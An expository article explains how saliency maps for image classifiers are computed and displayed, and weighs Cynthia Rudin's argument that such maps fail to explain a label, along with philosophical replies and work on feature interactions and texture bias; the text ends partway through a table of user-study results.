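# Why saliency maps often fail to explain a classifier's label to a human

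## What a saliency map is and how it is computed

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of a model's input for its importance to one of the model's outputs. The input is usually a photograph or a medical scan, and the model is usually an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign labels such as "cat" or "ambulance" to images. The map is usually displayed as colours over the original image, often red for high scores and blue for low ones. People use these maps to try to find out why a classifier gave a particular label. There is dispute over whether the maps can explain this, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a prominent critic who argues that a highlighted region is not an explanation. Much of the dispute is about how the scores are computed and how they are processed before being displayed.

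Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists half a dozen other names for these pictures, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. In vision research, "saliency map" also has an older meaning, a prediction of where people will look in an image. Researchers score these predictions against fixations, the spots where a viewer's gaze rests, and *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) compares scoring methods. A classifier's saliency map looks similar but is computed without human gaze data.

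### Logits, softmax and the target class

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, $x$, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel (red, green, blue) if the image is in colour. The classifier turns that list into one raw score per class, the logit. Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$. A function called softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

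The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Because the softmax denominator includes every logit, the probability of "cat" can rise when other logits fall, even if the "cat" logit doesn't change. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using logits to synthesise images typical of a class, and it also computes saliency maps from logits.

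Suppose a classifier labels four-pixel images as "cat" or "dog", and each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier is linear, so for each class it multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a logit. The weights are 3, −2, 4 and 2 for "cat" and 1, 2, −4 and 0 for "dog". An image with brightnesses 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 then has a "cat" logit of 3 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 3 and a "dog" logit of 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 73% for "cat" and 27% for "dog".

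A saliency map is computed from the model, the input and a target class, which is the label whose score the map describes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution method as one that takes a target output $c$ and returns a number for each input feature's contribution to the score $S_c$. The target class need not be the label that the classifier predicts. The same computation can produce a "dog" map for an image that the classifier labels "cat".

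Whoever computes a saliency map therefore has to choose which class's logit to map, and practices differ. Simonyan and colleagues' network distinguished 1,000 classes, so each photograph had 1,000 possible maps, and they printed the one for the top-scoring class. Ancona and colleagues say the usual choice is the image's correct class. When the network misclassifies an image, these two choices produce maps of different logits. A person who sees only one map can't tell whether the other 999 look different.

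### Gradient maps

The recipe of Simonyan and colleagues starts from the linear case, where the size of a weight is a fair measure of how much a pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that local stand-in are the gradient: for each pixel, the rate at which the logit would change if someone nudged the pixel's value. One pass of backpropagation, the routine that also supplies the gradients for training the network, delivers all of these rates at once. A colour pixel has three of them, one per channel. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest:

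$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{channel}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ij,\text{channel}}} \right|$$

In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so the "cat" map is 3, 2, 4, 2 and the "dog" map is 1, 2, 4, 0. The maps have the same values at the second and third pixels because taking the absolute value removes the sign, even though brightening either pixel raises one logit and lowers the other. Ancona and colleagues left this kind of map out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

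Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i^c(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient map, "cat" | Gradient map, "dog" | Gradient × input, "cat" | Gradient × input, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
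| Sum | | | | 3 | 2 |

The third pixel scores highest on both gradient maps and zero on the other two. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how much a small change in a pixel would change the output, while gradient times input measures how much the pixel contributed to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the stake and one that returns 10 times. Someone with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second should put the next dollar into the second, because it has the larger gradient. But the first produced 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, so it made the larger contribution. A drawback of gradient times input is that a black pixel always scores zero, even where its blackness is what matters.

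### Integrated Gradients and occlusion

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help where the gradient is zero (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods above give $x$ a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

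Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, typically an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$IG_i^c(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. This follows from a general property called completeness, which means that the numbers in the map add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

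The choice of baseline changes the map. With a black baseline, the four-pixel classifier gives the same "cat" map as gradient times input, with values of 3, −1, 0 and 1. With an all-white baseline, the values become 0, 1, −4 and −1. The second pixel now counts in favour of "cat", and the black pixel, which had a value of 0, now has the largest magnitude. Both maps satisfy completeness, but they compare the image with different baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that no other method in a certain family meets a short list of axioms, which has given Integrated Gradients a special status. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, restates that result along with newer proofs and cautions that each proof fixes the family of methods and the path in advance.

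Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers part of the image, runs the classifier again and records the drop in the target score:

$$R_{\text{patch}}^c(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with the patch covered})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the predicted label became "tennis ball". The method is slow because the network must run once for every position. The map also depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one photograph, and only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

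Covering one pixel at a time with black in the four-pixel case again gives 3, −1, 0, 1 for "cat". Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and single-pixel occlusion all give the same result when the model is linear. They also proved that the numbers for every group of pixels add up to the effect of removing the whole group only when the model is linear. A map with one number per pixel cannot show that two pixels matter only in combination. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which move from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire change to the first input. Another method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

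### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the inside of a convolutional network, a type of network that sweeps many small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern turns up. Filters in the late layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and their grids still keep track of position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and proceed in two steps. For each filter $k$ they average the gradient of the target logit over all $Z$ positions in the grid, which gives the filter a single weight:

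$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Then they add up the feature maps with those weights and set every negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM removes negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the scene. Without this step, the map sometimes highlighted more than the target object. A Grad-CAM map therefore contains no evidence against the target class.

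Averaging can also make a map misleading, because each filter gets one weight for the whole image. If a filter's activity in the top half raises the logit but the later layers don't use the bottom half, its activity in the bottom half still counts as positive. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network designed so that it could not use the lower part of the image. Most Grad-CAM-type methods still gave that part positive scores.

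These methods all date from 2013 to 2017 and are still taught. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) builds two of them from scratch, the gradient map and Grad-CAM. There are many variants, and some, such as guided backpropagation, alter the backward pass.

### From numbers to a picture

None of these formulas yields a picture. Someone still has to turn the numbers into colours, and each step on the way discards something.

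Saliency maps are often displayed without the sign of each pixel's importance. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) presents maps in two styles, one with absolute values and one with separate colours for positive and negative importance. Only the second lets a viewer tell whether a pixel counts for or against the label. A few pixels also usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) report in *SmoothGrad* that a map may look almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile. Pixels with values above the cap then all look equally important.

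The remaining numbers then have to fit a colour scale, commonly by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the range. In the four-pixel example, this turns the "cat" gradient map from 3, 2, 4, 2 into 0.5, 0, 1, 0 and the "dog" map from 1, 2, 4, 0 into 0.25, 0.5, 1, 0. The second pixel now differs between the maps although its gradient was the same in both, and the fourth now looks the same although its gradients differed. Rescaling each map separately also makes a map of tiny numbers look as bright as a map of large ones, so brightness doesn't measure how strong the evidence was.

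Colour can also make a saliency map harder to read. The popular "jet" scale runs from red through green to blue, and *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes that its colours interfere with those of the photograph underneath and that the unimportant regions still draw the eye. The direction of the scale also varies. In the opening figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks it in the occlusion panels. Some displays drop the gradations. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) compares heatmaps with contour lines and with plain masks, which show only whether a region is above or below a threshold.

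Grad-CAM maps also need enlarging. The last convolutional layer of VGG, a standard network of the period, has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell stands for 256 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. Interpolation blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs whose outlines are finer than anything the method computed. Pixel-level maps can mislead when they are combined with the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues display some of their results by scaling the photograph's pixels by the map, which leaves the photograph's detail in the display. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying a map by the image can produce an edge where the image has a sharp one, even if the map had none there.

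### Post hoc explanations and interpretable models

For a deep network, all of these maps are post hoc explanations. A separate procedure produces them after training, and the network itself is not understandable. In an interpretable model, a person can follow the model's own computation. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, count linear models and decision trees among the clearest examples of interpretable models, and warn that a post hoc explanation may not reflect the actual basis for a prediction.

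The four-pixel classifier is interpretable because its "cat" row, 3 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, is the complete calculation behind the logit, and a reader can check the model by checking that sum. A linear model with 50,000 pixels would be hard to read in practice because, as Mumuni and Mumuni observe, single pixels tell a person very little. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) attributes the demand for post hoc methods to the combination of this problem and the long, hard-to-follow computations of deep networks.

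Like the "cat" row, an Integrated Gradients map of a deep network adds up to the right total, but the network did not reach its logit by adding those numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the interactions between input features or "the logic employed by the network".

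## Rudin's argument, premise by premise

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sees the limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge as a reason to doubt that saliency maps explain a label at all. An earlier version, with "Please" at the front of the title, appeared at a 2018 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The final version came out in 2019, the date later writers usually give.

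The paper is mostly about courts, hospitals and lenders. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to follow or secret because a company owns it. Deep networks tend to be too complicated. She has several objections to explaining such models after the fact, including that people wrongly assume a black box must be more accurate and that the explanations don't match what the model computes. She discusses saliency maps under a different objection, that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. She gives them a few paragraphs and one figure, and calls the example low-stakes.

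Rudin opens that passage by supposing that both the classifier's prediction and the explanation are correct. Her complaint is therefore that saliency maps are incomplete, even when every number in them is right.

### The husky and the flute

The figure's three panels show a photograph of a Siberian husky and two saliency maps of it. One map is headed "Evidence for Animal Being a Siberian Husky" and the other "Evidence for Animal Being a Transverse Flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin concludes in the caption that saliency explains nothing except where the network is looking.

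In the caption, Rudin credits Chaofan Chen, a collaborator, and cites one reference, a public-domain photograph of a husky on Flickr. Rudin doesn't name the network or the saliency method, and the row is labeled only "Attention Maps", another name for saliency maps. So nobody can reproduce the figure from the paper.

This matters because some of the processing steps described above can make different maps look alike. If the method took absolute values, pixels that count against "flute" would look as bright as pixels that count for "husky", and the heading "evidence for" would be wrong. If each map was rescaled separately, a flute map with tiny values would look as bright as the husky map. The figure gives no logits or probabilities to help a reader tell whether either happened. It is an example of two labels sharing a map, but it can't show how common this is or which methods are prone to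 it.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

The passage on saliency maps contains four claims, and the paper as a whole argues for a fifth:

1. A map shows where the network looks but not what it does with what is there.
2. The maps for several classes, or for all of them, can be the same, and this happens often because maps tend to highlight edges.
3. Papers that show only the correct class's map hide the problem.
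4. The maps could be identical even if the model were always wrong.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin's claim that a saliency map shows where a classifier looks, but not what it does with that information, is mainly about the form of the answer, so readers can check much of it without an experiment. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the claim with estate agents who price a house. A black-box agent gives only the price. A "saliency" agent adds that the price depends on the roof and the backyard. An interpretable agent compares the roof and backyard with those of similar houses and shows how the comparison leads to the price.

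Rudin's wording in the earlier paper is stronger than the analogy supports. She writes that a map leaves out "all information" about how the network uses the relevant parts, but a signed map shows whether a region raised or lowered the score. A weaker claim holds for a deep network, that the map may show the direction of a region's effect but not which property of the region produced it. Rudin offers no experiment on whether people can still learn enough from a map to predict the model's behaviour.

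Rudin concedes that a map can help to determine which part of an image the classifier leaves out. But a blank region is evidence that the classifier ignored it only if the method identifies unused regions reliably, and some methods don't. Most Grad-CAM-type maps gave positive scores to a region that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use, and a gradient map can give a score of zero to an input that the output depends on.

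The claim about identical maps needs several kinds of evidence. One good example is enough to show that two labels *can* share a map, and the husky figure would be one if its method were known. Showing that this happens *often* requires measuring the similarity of maps over many images, classes and methods. To show that edges are the cause, saliency maps have to be compared with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using the classifier. Rudin cites neither kind of study in this passage, but later sections discuss both.

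Identical maps are a separate problem, because a method could give every label its own map and still not show what the network did with the highlighted regions. Two labels may also share a map for good reason. A dog's face is relevant to both "husky" and "malamute", so accurate maps for the two should overlap.

Rudin calls the habit of showing only the correct class's map an unfortunate trend, but she doesn't count how many papers do it. Some of the work described above fits her description. Ancona and colleagues call the correct class the usual choice, and Zeiler and Fergus plotted the correct class's probability. The Grad-CAM paper is an exception because it opens with separate "cat" and "dog" maps of one photograph. But that photograph contains both animals, so it is an easier test than asking for a "flute" map of a picture of a dog. Rudin adds that the habit gives people false confidence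 in the method and the model, which is a psychological claim that needs experiments with people.

The claim about a model that is always wrong follows from the strict version of the claim about identical maps. Suppose a classifier is always right and, for each image, its maps for all classes are identical. If we shuffle the names of its outputs so that no class keeps its own name, the new classifier is always wrong. Its map for "husky" is the old map for another class, but it looks the same because all the maps were identical. A person who sees only the map for the correct label can't tell the two classifiers apart. The argument is weaker when the maps are merely similar, and only experiments can show how badly one can damage a network before its maps change.

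### From a criticism of maps to a rule about models

Rudin needs two more premises to conclude that people should replace black-box models: that high-stakes decisions call for some understanding of the model, and that an interpretable model of similar accuracy is usually available. Without these premises, a hospital could accept every criticism of saliency maps, stop using the maps, and keep its black box because it has tested the model's accuracy. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, lists several authors who take roughly this view and would judge models by their reliability.

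Her best evidence that such models exist comes from tabular data. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Rudin also argues more generally that a finite dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set, and that a large set is likely to include a simple model.

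Rudin's argument is harder to make for images, where saliency maps are mostly used. A judge can understand a rule about age but not a rule about a single pixel, and Rudin acknowledges that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. For images, she proposes replacing the black box with a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images (examined in a later section).

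Rudin suggests two policies. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker policy would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Rudin and her colleagues keep a similar condition in their later paper, where they recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible".

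That paper still argues that a saliency map shows where a network is looking but not what it does with that part of the image. Its passage on the maps omits the husky and flute example and the claim that different labels get the same map. It argues instead that different saliency methods give different results, so a user can't tell which one to believe.

Rudin has more recently focused on the availability of good simple models. One proposal, in slides on her group's work from the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD (2025), is that software should list all the good models for a dataset so that people can choose among them. At a 2026 conference of the operations research society INFORMS, she spoke about a credit-scoring contest that used data from the company FICO. According to INFORMS (2026), entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, on the assumption that interpretable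 models would be less accurate. That assumption was false, and an interpretable model won one of the prizes.

In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models do as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, for instance when a program outlines organs in a scan. She also says nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Saliency maps don't come up in the interview, though she mentions that her students are creating a new interpretability framework for computer vision.

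### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's general argument against post hoc explanation starts by supposing that an explanation matches the original model perfectly. The explanation would then be the model, in a form people can understand, and nobody would need the black box. So if the black box is needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who calls this an unresolved dilemma: either the explanations are always right and the system is not a black box, or they are sometimes wrong and nobody can trust them.

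The explanations Rudin criticises are simpler models that imitate a black box. If the two models agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user may not know which. Sullivan cites a test in which the best feature-importance method only approached 85% agreement. The simpler model may also give the same outputs for different reasons. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data Rudin discusses, so a simple model could use race to imitate a black box that does not use it. She thinks this may be what went wrong when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

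The argument fits saliency maps less well. A gradient map lists the network's rates of change at one image, rather than imitating the network or predicting labels. If the software works, those numbers are exact. They become an approximation only when someone uses them to predict what the network would do with a different image. It is therefore more apt to call gradient maps incomplete than wrong.

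The argument itself also has a gap. It establishes that a simple explanation can't capture everything a complicated model does, but not that the explanation contains anything false. In the four-pixel example, keep the first, second and fourth pixels as they are and let the third take any brightness from 0 to 1. The "cat" logit is then at least 3 and the "dog" logit at most 2, so the label is always "cat". This is a correct and useful fact about one decision, though nobody could rebuild the classifier from it. Such facts are far harder to prove about a large network, but they would be no less true. *No silver bullet* (2023), a reply to the case for interpretable models, comes from research on logically rigorous explanations of this sort. It objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that even models such as decision trees need explaining.

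### The defence from idealisation

Some philosophers reply that a degree of falsehood is acceptable. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already argued that the field should first ask what it takes for someone to understand a model or a decision. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this approach against what he calls the rationalization objection, which he attributes to Rudin among others. In his reconstruction it has three premises:

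- The explanation computes a different function from the black box.
- The explanation is imperfectly faithful to the black box.
- An explanation with both of these defects probably provides no significant understanding.

Fleisher grants the two defects but denies that they rule out understanding. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as never interacting, yet students who learn it understand something about gases. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats share food. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. According to Fleisher, they help by making a model simple enough to grasp, marking which factors make no difference, and keeping attention on one causal pattern among many. Fleisher builds on earlier work by Potochnik, who now holds, in *Abandoning Veritism*, that the burden of proof lies with those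 who want to sideline what idealisations contribute.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that greys out different portions of an image, records how the network classifies each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are more like the original. The linear model works nothing like the network, but it can show which portions mattered to the label. Fleisher admits that explanation methods often disagree, a problem he returned to in a talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that there is no reason in principle to give up on the methods.

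This is a good answer to the charge that explanations must be wrong, but it doesn't settle which falsehoods are harmless. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but that nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This shifted blame from highways to farms. On the view of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The gas law meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions between molecules hardly matter. Sullivan finds that leading feature-importance methods often don't meet it.

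Fleisher's defence partly answers the claim that a map shows where but not what. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, and as the ability to use information about causes. LIME's linear model provides some of that ability, since a user can predict from it what greying out part of the image would do. But in his example of a success, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and LIME revealed this by showing that it used the background and not the animal. That is close to the use that Rudin concedes. The viewer also has to supply the word "snow", because the picture doesn't show whether the classifier responded to snow, whiteness or brightness.

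A saliency map that is the same for "husky" and "flute" can't be defended as an idealisation when someone asks why the network answered "husky" rather than "flute". That person wants to know what put one logit above the other, and a map that is identical for both labels leaves this out. Similarly, a gas law that gave the same pressure at every temperature could not explain why a tyre gets harder as it heats up, however simple the law was. The map may still be a fair simplification if the question is which parts of the photograph the network used at all.

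## Where a model looks and what it does there

Rudin claims that a saliency map shows where a network looks but not what it does there. Where it looks is the set of inputs that affect the output, with a score for how much each one matters. What it does there is the function that gives an output for every value those inputs could take. The fairest test of the claim uses a map in which every score is correct, because anything the map fails to explain is then due to its form and not to a faulty method.

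### A product and a sum

Two small models show the gap between where a model looks and what it does there. One multiplies its two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, and the other adds them, $g = x_1 + x_2$. Both inputs are 1, and we remove an input by setting it to 0.

| | $f = x_1x_2$ | $g = x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient map | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients map from zero | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
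| The same map, rescaled to sum to one | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Output after removing one input | 0 | 1 |

The gradient maps are identical. The Integrated Gradients maps differ in size, because completeness requires each map to sum to its model's output, but they match after rescaling. Replacing $f$ with $2x_1x_2$ removes the difference in size, since that model outputs 2, as $g$ does, and its Integrated Gradients map is 1, 1.

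The same saliency map can fit a model that multiplies two equal inputs and a model that adds them. Setting either input to 0 reduces the product to 0 but only halves the sum. In an image classifier, the product would be like a network that raises the "cat" logit only if it finds both ears and whiskers, while the sum would be like one that treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

A better way of scoring single inputs would not help. Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores in every group of inputs can add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model is linear. If a model multiplies two inputs and outputs 1, each input needs a score of 1, because removing either one loses the whole output. These scores add up to 2, but removing both inputs also loses only 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends this result to products of many inputs and conjectures that the smallest possible total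 error over all group removals grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The same limit applies to Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, where every input is 1. All three inputs get equal scores, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ affects the output twice as much as changing $x_1$. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also notes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other.

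To state an interaction, a method has to score combinations. Let $A$ be the output lost by removing an input or a group. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, start from this formula for the part of the output that needs both inputs:

$$A(1 \text{ and } 2) = A(1) + A(2) - A(\{1,2\})$$

The formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the product and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the sum, so it distinguishes them. Schnake and colleagues extend it to other logical combinations, including the absence of a feature. Their example is the sentence "That was not bad", which a language model rated as positive. An ordinary map gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". The combined scores showed that the two words mattered together and that either one alone contributed little.

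Integrated Hessians, a method from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applies Integrated Gradients to its own output, to measure how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$. For two different inputs and a baseline $x'$, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

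For the sum, the second derivative is zero, so the interaction is zero. For the product, the second derivative is 1 and the interaction is ¼ in each direction. The remaining ½ goes to the two inputs' "main effects", although neither input has any effect without the other, so even a method built for interactions can misrepresent a simple one.

Scores for pairs are also hard to display. A Grad-CAM map on a 14 by 14 grid has 196 cells, which a viewer can take in at a glance, but those cells form 19,110 pairs.

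Janizek and colleagues also describe a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are on, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input a score of 0, which is the same map as when both are off. But turning off either input would raise the output from 0 to 1, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the input.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that satisfy completeness and that score each feature separately when a model has no interactions, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-value method SHAP. They proved that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, the map alone cannot guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. In a model with one input, for example,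 completeness fixes the score as the output minus the output at the baseline, so the score is the same whether the output is rising or falling at the current input.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all the models a network could represent, and a user who knows more about the model can do better. A plain gradient also gives the right answer for very small changes. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not limited to the worst case.

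### Colour, texture and shape in the same pixels

The same pixels in a photograph carry several properties at once. A red patch on a bird's head has a colour, an outline and a texture, and highlighting the patch doesn't show which of these the classifier used. Similarly, a network could tell tricycles from bicycles by the number of wheels or by the look of a single wheel, and a good map would highlight wheels in both cases.

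In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. The network was right on 100% of the training images but on only 23% of test images that broke the link between digit and colour, so it had mostly learned the colours. It labelled one test image, a zero in the colour of the training nines, as a nine. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the digit's pixels, which was the correct location, but a viewer could easily conclude that the network had misread the digit's shape. Stammer and colleagues compare such maps to a child who points at something but can't say why it matters.

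*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network and a person can rely on different features of the same object. The experiment used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled the cat "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, chose the texture between 57% and 83% of the time.

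Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same ResNet-50 design on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The share of its choices based on shape rose from 22% to 81%. A map centred on the animal could be accurate for both versions of the network, even though they would label a cat with elephant skin differently.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that texture was the main cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they point out that in the 2018 images the texture also covered the background, and that the textures included small pieces of shape. They instead weakened one property at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys local shape. People kept 98% and 76% in the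 same two tests. With a modern training recipe, the same network kept 62% after the shuffling.

The features that networks rely on also vary by field. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. A viewer who assumes that a network recognised a highlighted object by its shape would therefore make different mistakes in different fields. Both teams identified these features by altering images and recording how the labels changed.

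Altering an image can also show which properties of a highlighted patch the model uses. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tested ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that compares image patches, as Rudin recommends. They changed the hue, saturation, contrast, texture or shape of a photograph and measured how far the similarity score fell. For one pair of patches, texture, contrast and shape mattered and hue did not, though a person might have expected the match to depend on the green colour. Highlighting a patch can therefore leave out what the model uses there, even when the highlighting doesn't come from a post hoc map.

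### Concept Relevance Propagation

Some methods try to supply the missing "what" by splitting a saliency map into several maps, one for each concept the network may have recognised. Concept Relevance Propagation, from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, does this with the network's own filters. It builds on an older method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which starts from the target logit and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. If neuron $i$ supplied the amount $z_{ij}$ of neuron $j$'s total input $z_j$, it receives the same fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance:

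$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

The newer method adds three steps:

1. At a chosen layer, it blocks the relevance of every filter except one and continues backwards to the pixels. This gives a map for that filter alone.
2. It adds up the map to get the filter's share of the logit, and ranks the filters by their shares.
3. For each top filter, it finds the images in a dataset for which the filter was most relevant to a label, and crops them to the relevant parts. A person looks at these examples and names the concept.

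For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary saliency map highlighted the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. Achtibat and colleagues also made separate maps for individual features, each with a set of examples, and named the sets "dots", "red spot", "black eyes" and "stripes". The dots on the bird's body were the most relevant feature. The examples for "red spot" were all red, which suggests that colour mattered.

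Achtibat and colleagues also tested the method on people recruited online, with 25 participants for each of five explanation methods. They trained one network to use a thick black border around the image and another that did not use it. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
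|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89% | 73% |
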